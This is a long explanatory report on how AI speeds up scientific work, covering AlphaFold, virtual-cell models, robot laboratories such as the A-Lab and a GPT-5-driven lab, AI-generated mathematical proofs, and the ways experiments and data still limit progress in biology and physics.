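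Crystallographers began to use AlphaFold's predictions as starting points for molecular replacement. For proteins with no measured relative, the share of crystal structures solved this way rose by 21 percentage points. AlphaFold sped up the last step of the experiment, but crystallographers still had to do the slow work of growing crystals.

Mohnen and Gans ranked 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts confidently, then compared how deposits changed for well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. A third study, by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose papers build on AlphaFold with other structural biologists, after matching them on their earlier careers.

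| Outcome | Study | Change associated with AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| All experimental structures | Hill and Stein | None visible |
| All structures of fully predicted proteins | Mohnen and Gans | 41% more |
| Further structures of proteins already measured | Mohnen and Gans | 64% more |
| First structures of unmeasured proteins | Mohnen and Gans | No rise |
| Structures from researchers who build on AlphaFold | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | 45% to 49% more |
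| Papers by those researchers | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | 2.5% more |

The studies in the first two rows are both working papers, and the conflict between them is unresolved. Both could be right if researchers had moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, but Hill and Stein found that the average confidence score of measured proteins had barely changed and, if anything, had fallen by a point.

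The figures for individual researchers probably overstate the effect, because ambitious or well-funded researchers may adopt new tools first, and matching can only partly correct for this. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, also acknowledges DeepMind's support. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the result as an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the 45% to 49% refers to all structures these researchers submitted. The study also reports that their structures tended to be more unusual. Mohnen and Gans, however, found that structures with new folds became less common for well-predicted proteins. If they are right, AlphaFold is shifting experiments towards familiar folds, and future models will have less data on the proteins that today's models predict least accurately.

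The benefits for other biologists are clearer. About 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had a measured structure before 2021. Hill and Stein compared research on these with research on the rest, for which AlphaFold supplied a first structure. After the release, papers on the unmeasured proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the others, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), which summarises a later version of their study. The unmeasured proteins were already gaining attention before AlphaFold, so Hill and Stein had to subtract that trend. Their comparison also can't show how much of the rise was extra research rather than biologists switching from other proteins.

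Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation in zebrafish shows how a prediction can lead to a discovery. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structures suggested that three sperm proteins, one of them with no known role in reproduction, join together to bind Bouncer. The team then did experiments to confirm this.

### From a structure to a treatment

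AlphaFold has so far had less effect on drug discovery. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether drug-like molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug. They found no significant increase for proteins that had gained a structure from AlphaFold. The estimate is imprecise, and companies leave much of their testing unpublished. Biologists had also spent fifty years measuring protein structures, starting with the proteins most relevant to disease, so the rest may be less useful as drug targets.

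Even for a useful target, predicting the structure saves only part of the early work. The conventional project takes four years of discovery and 10.5 years of trials and review. If finding the structure took a full year of discovery and AlphaFold made it instant, the project would run 1.07 times faster. AlphaFold would have saved little or no time on rentosertib, because crystal structures of its target, TNIK, were already available.

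A structure helps chemists design a molecule that blocks a protein, but it doesn't show what blocking the protein will do to a patient. Eli Lilly's semagacestat blocked its target well enough to reduce amyloid, but patients who took it declined faster than those on placebo. A more accurate structure of the enzyme might have led to a more selective drug, but it could not have shown whether lowering amyloid in this way would help patients. To predict that, researchers would need a model of what happens in the cell and the rest of the body after the drug binds.

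### Can the success be repeated with whole cells?

Several groups are trying to build such a model, usually called a virtual cell. Most start with single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of each gene in a cell, giving a rough measure of which genes are active. Developers train the models on tens of millions of these profiles, often by having them predict hidden values from the visible ones, as a language model fills in missing words. They then train them further on results from experiments in which biologists switched particular genes on or off. A useful virtual cell should predict the result of a change nobody has tried.

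In August 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such deep-learning models in *Nature Methods*. One test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict the other pairs. The competing method just added up the two single effects:

change(A and B) = change(A) + change(B)

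Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this sum, even though the sum cannot account for any interaction between the two genes. A second test used genes that had not been altered in the training data, and no deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average of the training results. The linear model improved when it used data from other gene-switching experiments, but gained little from the huge collections of data on undisturbed cells.

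Developers of these models dispute the scoring. Most genes barely react to most changes, so a model that always predicts the average result has a small error without learning anything about the particular gene. Later in 2025, a group led by the company Shift Bioscience reported that deep-learning models beat such baselines on measures that correct for this. In early 2026, researchers at GenBio AI, which develops biological models, compared more than 600 models and found that some still lost to simple baselines while others clearly beat them. The best models are therefore probably ahead of the baselines by now, but by a much smaller margin than AlphaFold had in 2020.

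The closest equivalent to CASP is the Virtual Cell Challenge, first run in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. The institute measured about 300,000 human stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 genes, and kept some of the results secret. Some entrants found they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions without making them more realistic. CASP has less trouble with this because an atom has a measurable position, so it is clear how close a prediction is. Biologists have yet to agree on how to judge whether a predicted cell is close to a real one.

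They also lack the data. In a 2024 proposal for building virtual cells, Charlotte Bunne and dozens of colleagues called for many more experiments that deliberately alter cells, across more cell types and over time, with measurements of proteins and of a cell's surroundings as well as RNA. One difficulty is the number of possible experiments. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can be paired in about 200 million ways. At 1,000 cells per pair, roughly what the Virtual Cell Challenge used for each gene, testing every pair in one type of cell would take 200 billion cells. Tahoe-100M, one of the largest public collections of drug-treated cells in 2025, had 100 million. A good model would not need data on every pair, just as AlphaFold did not need every protein, but nobody knows how many it would need.

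Another difficulty is that measuring a cell's contents kills it, as Transformer points out. Researchers can compare different cells at different times but can't follow the full contents of one cell as it changes. Older records often help little because laboratories didn't collect them for AI and left out conditions that matter. Some investors now favour companies that produce their own new data, and robots could do part of that work. Cells in a dish are also very different from a patient. Even a perfect model of one breast tumour cell, for example, would miss the signals the tumour sends to prepare other organs for its spread.

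### The dispute over an enzyme system

AI can also save time by searching data that biologists already have. In September 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Claude models had made such a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The models searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and picked out 20 promising cases. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such an analysis.

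One copy found a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew of the enzyme but, according to Anthropic, had not described the arrangement around it. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) names the system ART and argues that conventional searches would miss such arrangements because they look only for features chosen in advance.

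Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had studied it for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic denies having used them. Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He thought the model might have trained on information about it, but that Anthropic's scientists had more likely given Claude more guidance than the announcement implied. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

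The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. If information from Copenhagen did reach the model, the 21 hours would partly measure recall, the same problem that makes it hard to test models on past clinical trials. Otherwise, the search was a real gain in speed, but comparing it with the four years in Copenhagen would be unfair because those years covered much more than one search.

On either account, the biology is at an early stage. Anthropic's team found the repeats' RNA in data from an infection experiment that others had published in 2022. They then put the repeats into *E. coli*, which also produced short pieces of RNA from them. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the team has not yet shown that the enzyme works, let alone that anyone could use the system to edit genes. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats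 in 1987 and took another twenty years to show that they help bacteria fight viruses. Modern tools should make it much quicker to find out what ART does, but someone still has to disable its genes one at a time, infect bacteria with the altered viruses and see what changes.

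## The A-Lab: experiments run by robots

Robots could take over some of that bench work. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The best known is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It makes inorganic solids, a class that includes ceramics and battery electrodes, by mixing powders and baking them in a furnace. In November 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. They have since conceded that the compounds were not necessarily new to science. The run still shows which parts of an experiment robots can speed up.

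### From target to powder

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose which compounds to make. They searched the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures, for compounds that should be stable but were missing from the main database of measured crystals. They dropped toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, along with any composition that appeared in a handbook or in recipes extracted from 24,000 papers. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 should survive contact with air, and the team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

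Software then proposed up to five recipes for each target. One model searched 33,000 published procedures for similar materials and reused their ingredients, as a chemist might. A second model estimated the temperature.

The robots weighed out the powders, mixed them with ethanol for nine minutes and dried the slurry in crucibles. An arm loaded up to eight crucibles at a time into one of four furnaces, which heated up slowly, held the chosen temperature for four hours and then cooled. For a recipe at 1,000 °C, about seven hours passed before cooling began. Another arm then ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.

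Each crystalline compound scatters X-rays in its own pattern. A machine-learning model trained on known patterns predicted which compounds the powder contained. A second program checked the prediction by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. The run counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the powder.

When a recipe fell short, an algorithm revised it based on the compounds that had formed along the way. Some intermediate compounds are so stable that they hardly react further. The reaction to make one target, an oxide of calcium, iron and phosphorus, kept stopping at two such compounds, which would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom by turning into the target. The algorithm found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 thousandths, and the yield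 rose by about 70%.

### The dispute over the 41 compounds

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that it had "very serious problems", according to Chemistry World (2024). He then re-examined the products with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that none of the products was new.

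They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 products that supposedly made up most of the powder in their samples. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too badly to identify the product. The A-Lab correctly identified three compounds, but other chemists had already reported them.

The most common error, in 24 cases, was overlooking disorder. In a computed crystal every element has its own positions, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. If chemists already know the disordered version, a claim to have made an ordered one needs evidence of the order. X-rays may not provide that evidence, because elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, scatter X-rays almost equally. Five of the A-Lab's products were probably disordered lead antimony oxides already described in the 1980s.

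Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could have done the refinement better, but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform. They had also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had checked the work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes (a different 36 from those the critics counted) and found the other four inconclusive. The team dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

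The critics were therefore right about novelty. The two sides still count successes differently, because Szymanski and colleagues accept a disordered version of a target as a success while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a known material. The robots seem to have made dozens of specified powders with little help, but the software's criteria for identifying them were too loose. Making the powders took 17 days, and publishing an agreed account of them took more than two years. If every batch needs that kind of checking, faster synthesis will mostly lengthen the wait for experts who can read X-ray patterns.

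### What the furnace allows

A robot can save time compared with a chemist by working at night, handling many samples at once and choosing better experiments. These gains differ in size and in what they speed up.

If heating and cooling take 12 hours in total, a robot that can reload the furnace at any hour completes 14 runs a week. A chemist who loads it once each weekday completes five, so the robot is 2.8 times faster. For quick manual tasks, a robot working 168 hours a week instead of 40 gets 4.2 times as much done. Furnace work gains less because furnaces already run unattended overnight.

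Adding furnaces raises throughput but leaves latency as it was. If F furnaces each hold b samples, a run takes t hours, and a problem needs r runs that each depend on the one before, then

samples per day = F · b · 24/t

time to solve the problem = r · t

The A-Lab's algorithm gives a realistic example of a chain of runs. It first tests a mixture 300 °C below the recommended temperature to see which intermediates form, then goes up in steps of 100 °C, for up to four runs in sequence. The figures below are for eight samples per furnace and 12 hours per run.

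| Furnaces | Samples per day | Time for four dependent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 days |
| 4 | 64 | 2 days |
| 40 | 640 | 2 days |

A laboratory with spare furnaces could heat the same mixture at all four temperatures at once and finish in 12 hours, though some runs would be wasted. This works when there are few possible next steps, but not when a result determines which powders to mix next and there are too many combinations to try them all.

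Smarter selection shortens the chain by removing runs. The A-Lab keeps a list of the reactions observed in its experiments. If the first, cooler run produces intermediates that have already led to failure, the algorithm drops the mixture, and the chain takes 12 hours instead of 48. Szymanski and colleagues say this kind of inference can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%.

In the 2023 run, though, learning from experiments contributed fairly little. Of the 36 confirmed compounds, 30 came from the initial recipes modelled on published ones, and the algorithm found working recipes for the other six after the initial ones failed. The robots also worked well below capacity, testing 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* reported that the A-Lab could test up to 200 samples a day, but its single X-ray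 machine took eight minutes per scan, which allows at most 180.

Eleven of the 17 outright failures happened because the reactions were too slow. Chemists normally deal with this by heating the powder for longer or at a higher temperature, or by grinding it again halfway through, but the algorithm couldn't order any of these steps. When the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. A future A-Lab could do this itself, but some of its runs would then take longer.

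### How much better the choices are

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments such systems save. It uses the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median across published comparisons was 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100.

The usual baseline was choosing experiments at random, which no competent chemist does. Comparisons with people are rare and show a smaller advantage. When the only variable was a furnace temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best value and an algorithm needed ten. In a harder test with ten variables, 50 chemists competed with an algorithm to raise the yield of a reaction. After five experiments the chemists' yields were 15% higher, but by the fifteenth the algorithm had overtaken them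 on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. So algorithms seem to have a real advantage over people when there are many variables, but only after they have gathered some data.

Some of the larger factors also need closer examination. One laboratory that makes light-emitting nanocrystals gets a factor of 37.5 because its algorithm beat the best of 150 earlier experiments in only four rounds. But the algorithm had learned from those 150, so the whole project took slightly more experiments than the reference method.

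Fewer experiments do not always mean less time, either. Suppose a random search needs 96 recipes and an algorithm needs 16, the median sixfold saving. In a furnace that holds one sample and takes 12 hours per run, the random search takes 48 days and the algorithm takes 8. But four furnaces with eight places each can test all 96 random recipes in three runs, or a day and a half. An algorithm that waits for each result before choosing the next recipe would still take 8 days. If it chose eight at a time and still needed only 16, it would take one day, which is 1.5 times as fast as the random search. The more samples a laboratory can run in parallel, the less time the algorithm saves, though it still saves materials.

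### Results up to 2026

The next table gives some of the strongest published results. The first three come from the review by Adesiji and colleagues. The enzyme results come from SAMPLE, which repeatedly designs, builds and tests proteins, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The catalyst results come from a University of Liverpool robot that moves between instruments on wheels. In *Science in Parliament* (2025), its developers call it the first "mobile robotic chemist". In every row, the people who built or ran the laboratory measured the gain.

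| Task | Baseline | Reported gain | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough 3D-printed structures | Testing a grid of 600 designs | 18 times fewer experiments | Real |
| Gold nanoparticles | Random choice | 10 times fewer experiments | Real |
| Palladium films | Random choice | 100 times fewer experiments | Simulated from real data |
| Heat-resistant enzymes (2024) | The starting enzymes | At least 12 °C more heat tolerance | Real |
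| Catalysts that make hydrogen using light (2020) | The starting mixture | Six times as active | Real |
| Cheaper protein production (2026) | Best published recipe | 40% lower cost per gram | Real |

One cannot rank these laboratories by the size of their gains. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that such studies use different materials, equipment and endpoints, and that an improvement over a starting mixture does not show how quickly a person would have found it.

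The last row comes from OpenAI, a frontier AI developer, which connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of burst bacteria instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds. The best produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe.

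Part of the saving came from producing 27% more protein per litre. The mixture also became about 23% cheaper per litre, but people seem to be responsible for most of that reduction. The robots' standard protocol used less bacterial extract and DNA than the earlier recipe, where these two ingredients made up over 90% of the cost. Based on the published figures, using less of them accounts for roughly four-fifths of the saving per litre. GPT-5 still found mixtures that produced more protein from less extract.

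Costs fell sharply after the third round, but several things had changed at once. Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the extract, and GPT-5 had gained internet access and a copy of the paper describing the recipe it had to beat. Nobody tested a simpler algorithm or a human team on the same robots for comparison. Smith and colleagues also took the $698 figure for the earlier recipe from its paper instead of repeating the recipe in their own laboratory, so differences between laboratories may have affected the result. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the gain still has to be shown for other proteins. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared in easily visible amounts.

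The project took six months. Each mixture normally incubated for 20 hours, so the six rounds required at least five days of waiting, or about 3% of that time. The rest went into running hundreds of plates, preparing materials, fixing the protocol and deciding what to do next. More robots and better planning could shorten most of that, so this kind of experiment could plausibly run ten times faster.

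By Amdahl's law, instant planning would most speed up the laboratories that spend the largest share of their time planning. In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, the engineer Kevin Meyer recalls testing catheters early in his career, when one hour in a fluid bath needed two days of planning and analysis. Instant planning and analysis would have made that work 17 times faster. If a chemist spends one hour planning a 12-hour furnace run, instant planning would save 8% of the time. Companies have started to invest in robotic laboratories. Periodic Labs, co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who also co-wrote the A-Lab paper, raised $300 million in 2025 to build robotic laboratories for making powders.

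### What robots still do badly

Most self-driving laboratories do one kind of work on uniform samples. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* says that a narrow scope and equipment that did not work well together limited the early ones. People still do many chores. At the A-Lab, they stock the vials, crucibles and powders, clean the sample holders and deal with faults. At Ginkgo, they prepared the ingredients and loaded them onto the machines.

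Language models make such laboratories easier to program, but a wrong command can break equipment or create a hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out. Ginkgo's software therefore checked every design before running it. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had serious design errors, one of them caused by a unit conversion mistake.

Work with living animals is much harder to automate. Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit told Transformer that biologists constantly make small decisions based on faint signals, and that nobody can yet reproduce the human hand. Robots would have to hold a wriggling mouse pup, or feel from a slight resistance that an electrode is in the wrong place. According to Transformer, automating this work is likely to take years, if not decades, even if robotics improves at a superhuman pace.

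Smith and colleagues are more optimistic, predicting that within a few years autonomous laboratories will "increasingly supplant traditional labwork". Their evidence comes from moving small volumes of liquid between plastic plates, which is close to what factory robots already do well. It supports the prediction for chemistry and cell-free biology but gives little support for it in surgery on mice. Kimmel thinks that superintelligent AI and better hardware together could make autonomous biology more realistic. Robots that could handle mice would let a laboratory run many more animal studies at once, but a mouse would still take about three weeks to gestate and another six to eight weeks to reach breeding age.

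## Mathematics and particle physics: what reasoning can do without new data

A mathematical proof is a chain of logical steps from agreed assumptions, so a good enough reasoner could in principle find one without experiments or observations. Particle physicists also spend much of their time on equations, but they eventually need data to find out which equations describe nature. So if AI supplies vast amounts of reasoning, mathematics should speed up much more than particle physics.

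### Machine-made proofs in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the one remaining problem, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

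Those problems had known answers, but OpenAI has also tried its models on open questions. It announced one such result in May and ten more in August (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If that means three hours per group, one copy of the model would need about seven weeks to produce all the results, while 372 copies running in parallel would finish in an afternoon.

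The manuscripts contain claimed solutions to some famous questions, including one about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). But the model failed on thousands of other problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish those problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model solves reliably.

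In September OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the 88 hours leave out some of the human work. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that with Claude's help he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years.

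### Checking becomes the delay

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take years. It is faster to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language, and have a small program called the kernel check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of OpenAI's October results came with such a formal proof. Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, reports 42% of the main results. The two may have counted differently. OpenAI has promised to keep adding formal proofs, but on either count, more than half of the results still depend on human readers.

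OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised fourteen others. Formal checking is good at catching this kind of error, because Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

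Formal checking is getting faster. In September, a group of Claude models needed 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By 9 November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours, about nine times faster. The next day, news came of a formal check of the proof Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The full argument is more than 500 pages long. If this pace continues, the logic of the October manuscripts may be checked soon.

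Lean cannot check whether the code proves what the accompanying paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code contain different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. His study appeared four weeks after the announcement, whereas the model took 17 hours to translate and verify its solution.

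People may never read some of the proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, and CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* puts its length at roughly 250,000 pages. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it. The day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

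Whether this slows mathematics depends on who has to understand the proof. Other AI systems can build on a verified theorem immediately, so progress doesn't have to wait for human readers unless people want to choose the next questions themselves. Applying mathematics still takes time. CNA, written by a mathematician, gives the example of compressed sensing, a method from the mid-2000s that lets MRI machines make an image from far fewer measurements. American regulators cleared the first scanner software based on it about a decade later.

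### Waiting for colliders

In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use to describe every force except gravity, is mathematically sound. The model's proof does not rely on the approximations physicists usually make. Five physicists took about two weeks to satisfy themselves that the Lean code addressed the right problem, though they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

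The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". That is good evidence that a shortage of thinkers can delay mathematics for decades. But Witten doesn't expect the proof to change how physicists work, because the theory's predictions already match experiments very closely.

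Physicists, by contrast, are short of data, and Kelly and Amodei both use particle physics as their example of this problem. The Standard Model, built on Yang–Mills theory, fits almost every measurement from particle colliders but leaves out gravity and dark matter. Theorists have proposed hundreds of ways to extend it, many of which add particles too heavy or too rare for existing machines to detect. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has long-term plans for collecting more data.

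| Machine | Main steps | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | Approved in 1994, first beam in 2008 | 2010 to 2026 |
| High-Luminosity LHC | Upgrade during a shutdown that began in 2026 | About 2030 to 2041 |
| Future Circular Collider, for electrons and positrons | Decision expected around 2028, construction in the 2030s | From the late 2040s |
| Future Circular Collider, for protons | New magnets in the same tunnel | From the 2070s |

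The last two machines depend on governments agreeing to pay for a tunnel about 91 kilometres long. Once a collider runs, physicists still need years of data. Random uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of collisions, so halving it takes four times as many.

More thinking can still help in the meantime. In 2021, physicists near Chicago announced that the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, was slightly more magnetic than the Standard Model predicted. The gap was 4.2 times the uncertainty, so many hoped that unknown particles were responsible. By 2025, theorists had recalculated the prediction, largely with supercomputers, and the gap had disappeared. Better theorists might have reached the new prediction sooner.

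Better analysis can also reduce the number of collisions physicists need. In 2019 physicists estimated that the upgraded LHC would detect pairs of Higgs particles with a significance of about 4 standard deviations. By 2025 they expected more than 7, mainly because neural networks and other methods had become better at identifying the relevant collisions. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the improvement has the same effect as recording about three times as many collisions. Kelly's claim that even much smarter physicists would learn nothing new without a collider is therefore too strong.

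### Where reasoning runs out

Some questions will stay open however well physicists analyse their data. Bayes' rule shows why. For two theories A and B and data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

The left side is the posterior odds, which measure how much more probable A is than B given the data. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which make the same comparison before the data. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each theory. If the prior odds are 3 to 1 and the data are 20 times as probable under A, the posterior odds are 60 to 1. If the data are equally probable under both theories, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Greater intelligence can't change that result, because the data contain no information about which of the two theories is right.

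Physicists don't know whether neutrinos, which are extremely light particles that hardly interact with anything, are their own antiparticles. The two possibilities give almost identical predictions for every experiment so far, but they differ on whether certain atomic nuclei can decay in a particular way. Experiments have put the half-life of this decay above 10²⁶ years, if it happens at all, so physicists have to watch tonnes of material for years to find out.

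A reasoner can still give one theory higher prior odds, for example because it is simpler, but elegant theories are sometimes wrong. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a single theory of the three forces in the Standard Model. It fitted the existing data and explained why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly. It also predicted that protons decay, with an average lifetime of around 10³¹ years or less. Physicists filled a tank in an Ohio salt mine with thousands of tonnes of water and watched for proton decays. By 1983 they had seen none, which ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

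The limit applies only when the likelihood ratio is 1 for all existing data. Scientists often don't know whether it is, because they haven't worked out everything their theories imply or looked at every relevant record. Kelly's critics see most of their opportunity in this unfinished work.

### Getting more from each observation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) uses a story to argue that reasoning can draw a great deal from little data. In a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The message lasts about a month and a half and is a single picture from another universe. After studying it for ten years, people work out much of that universe's geometry. After a few more pictures, sent ten years apart, they know much of its physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He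 claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

Three video frames of a falling object are the fewest that can show acceleration. But over a one-metre fall, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by less than a nanometre, about a millionth of what a webcam can resolve, so the frames provide almost no evidence for one theory over the other (the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1). Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps as less likely than Newton's theory. He also says that one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

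His story even illustrates that limit. After ten years of work on the first picture, the best minds on the planet still have two rival theories. They can rule one out only when they receive the first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes of flickering to arrive.

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, adds historical examples of neglected possibilities. For instance, ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. *Think Twice* also describes a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the participants already knew his face, and picking one person out of a thousand familiar ones takes only about 10 bits. A scientist facing a new disease has no such list to choose from.

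The reply also proposes choosing experiments better, running them faster and more efficiently, and running more of them in parallel. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), develops this idea. It accepts that slow steps limit the overall speed-up, as in Amdahl's law, but argues that a better thinker can replace slow tests with quick ones, combine several tests in one experiment, or skip a test by building something that works whichever theory is true.

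Skipping a test carries little risk when there are few possibilities and a design can allow for each of them. In 1977, engineers launched an early navigation satellite whose clock had a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about three weeks and saw the clock run fast, as Einstein's theory predicted. Doctors can rarely prepare for both outcomes in this way when a drug might either save or kill a patient.

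### How much one experiment can tell

The gain from better experiments can be large. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. A yes/no test can at best halve the number remaining, so identifying the right one takes at least ten tests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A test with 32 equally likely outcomes cuts the number to a thirty-second, so two are enough, since 32² is also 1,024. In general, the number of tests n must satisfy

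n ≥ log₂ H / log₂ k

where H is the number of hypotheses and k the number of outcomes per test.

The ten yes/no tests can also run at the same time. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 blood samples is infected. A laboratory numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. It then makes ten mixtures, one for each digit, with a drop from every sample that has a 1 in that position. Writing 1 for each positive mixture and 0 for each negative one, in order, gives the infected sample's number in binary. If each test took a year, running all ten together would take one year instead of ten.

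Pooled testing works because blood samples can be mixed, but nobody can combine 512 theories of ageing in one animal to see whether the true one is among them. If there are 1,024 hypotheses and each test can check only one, finding the right one takes about 512 tests on average.

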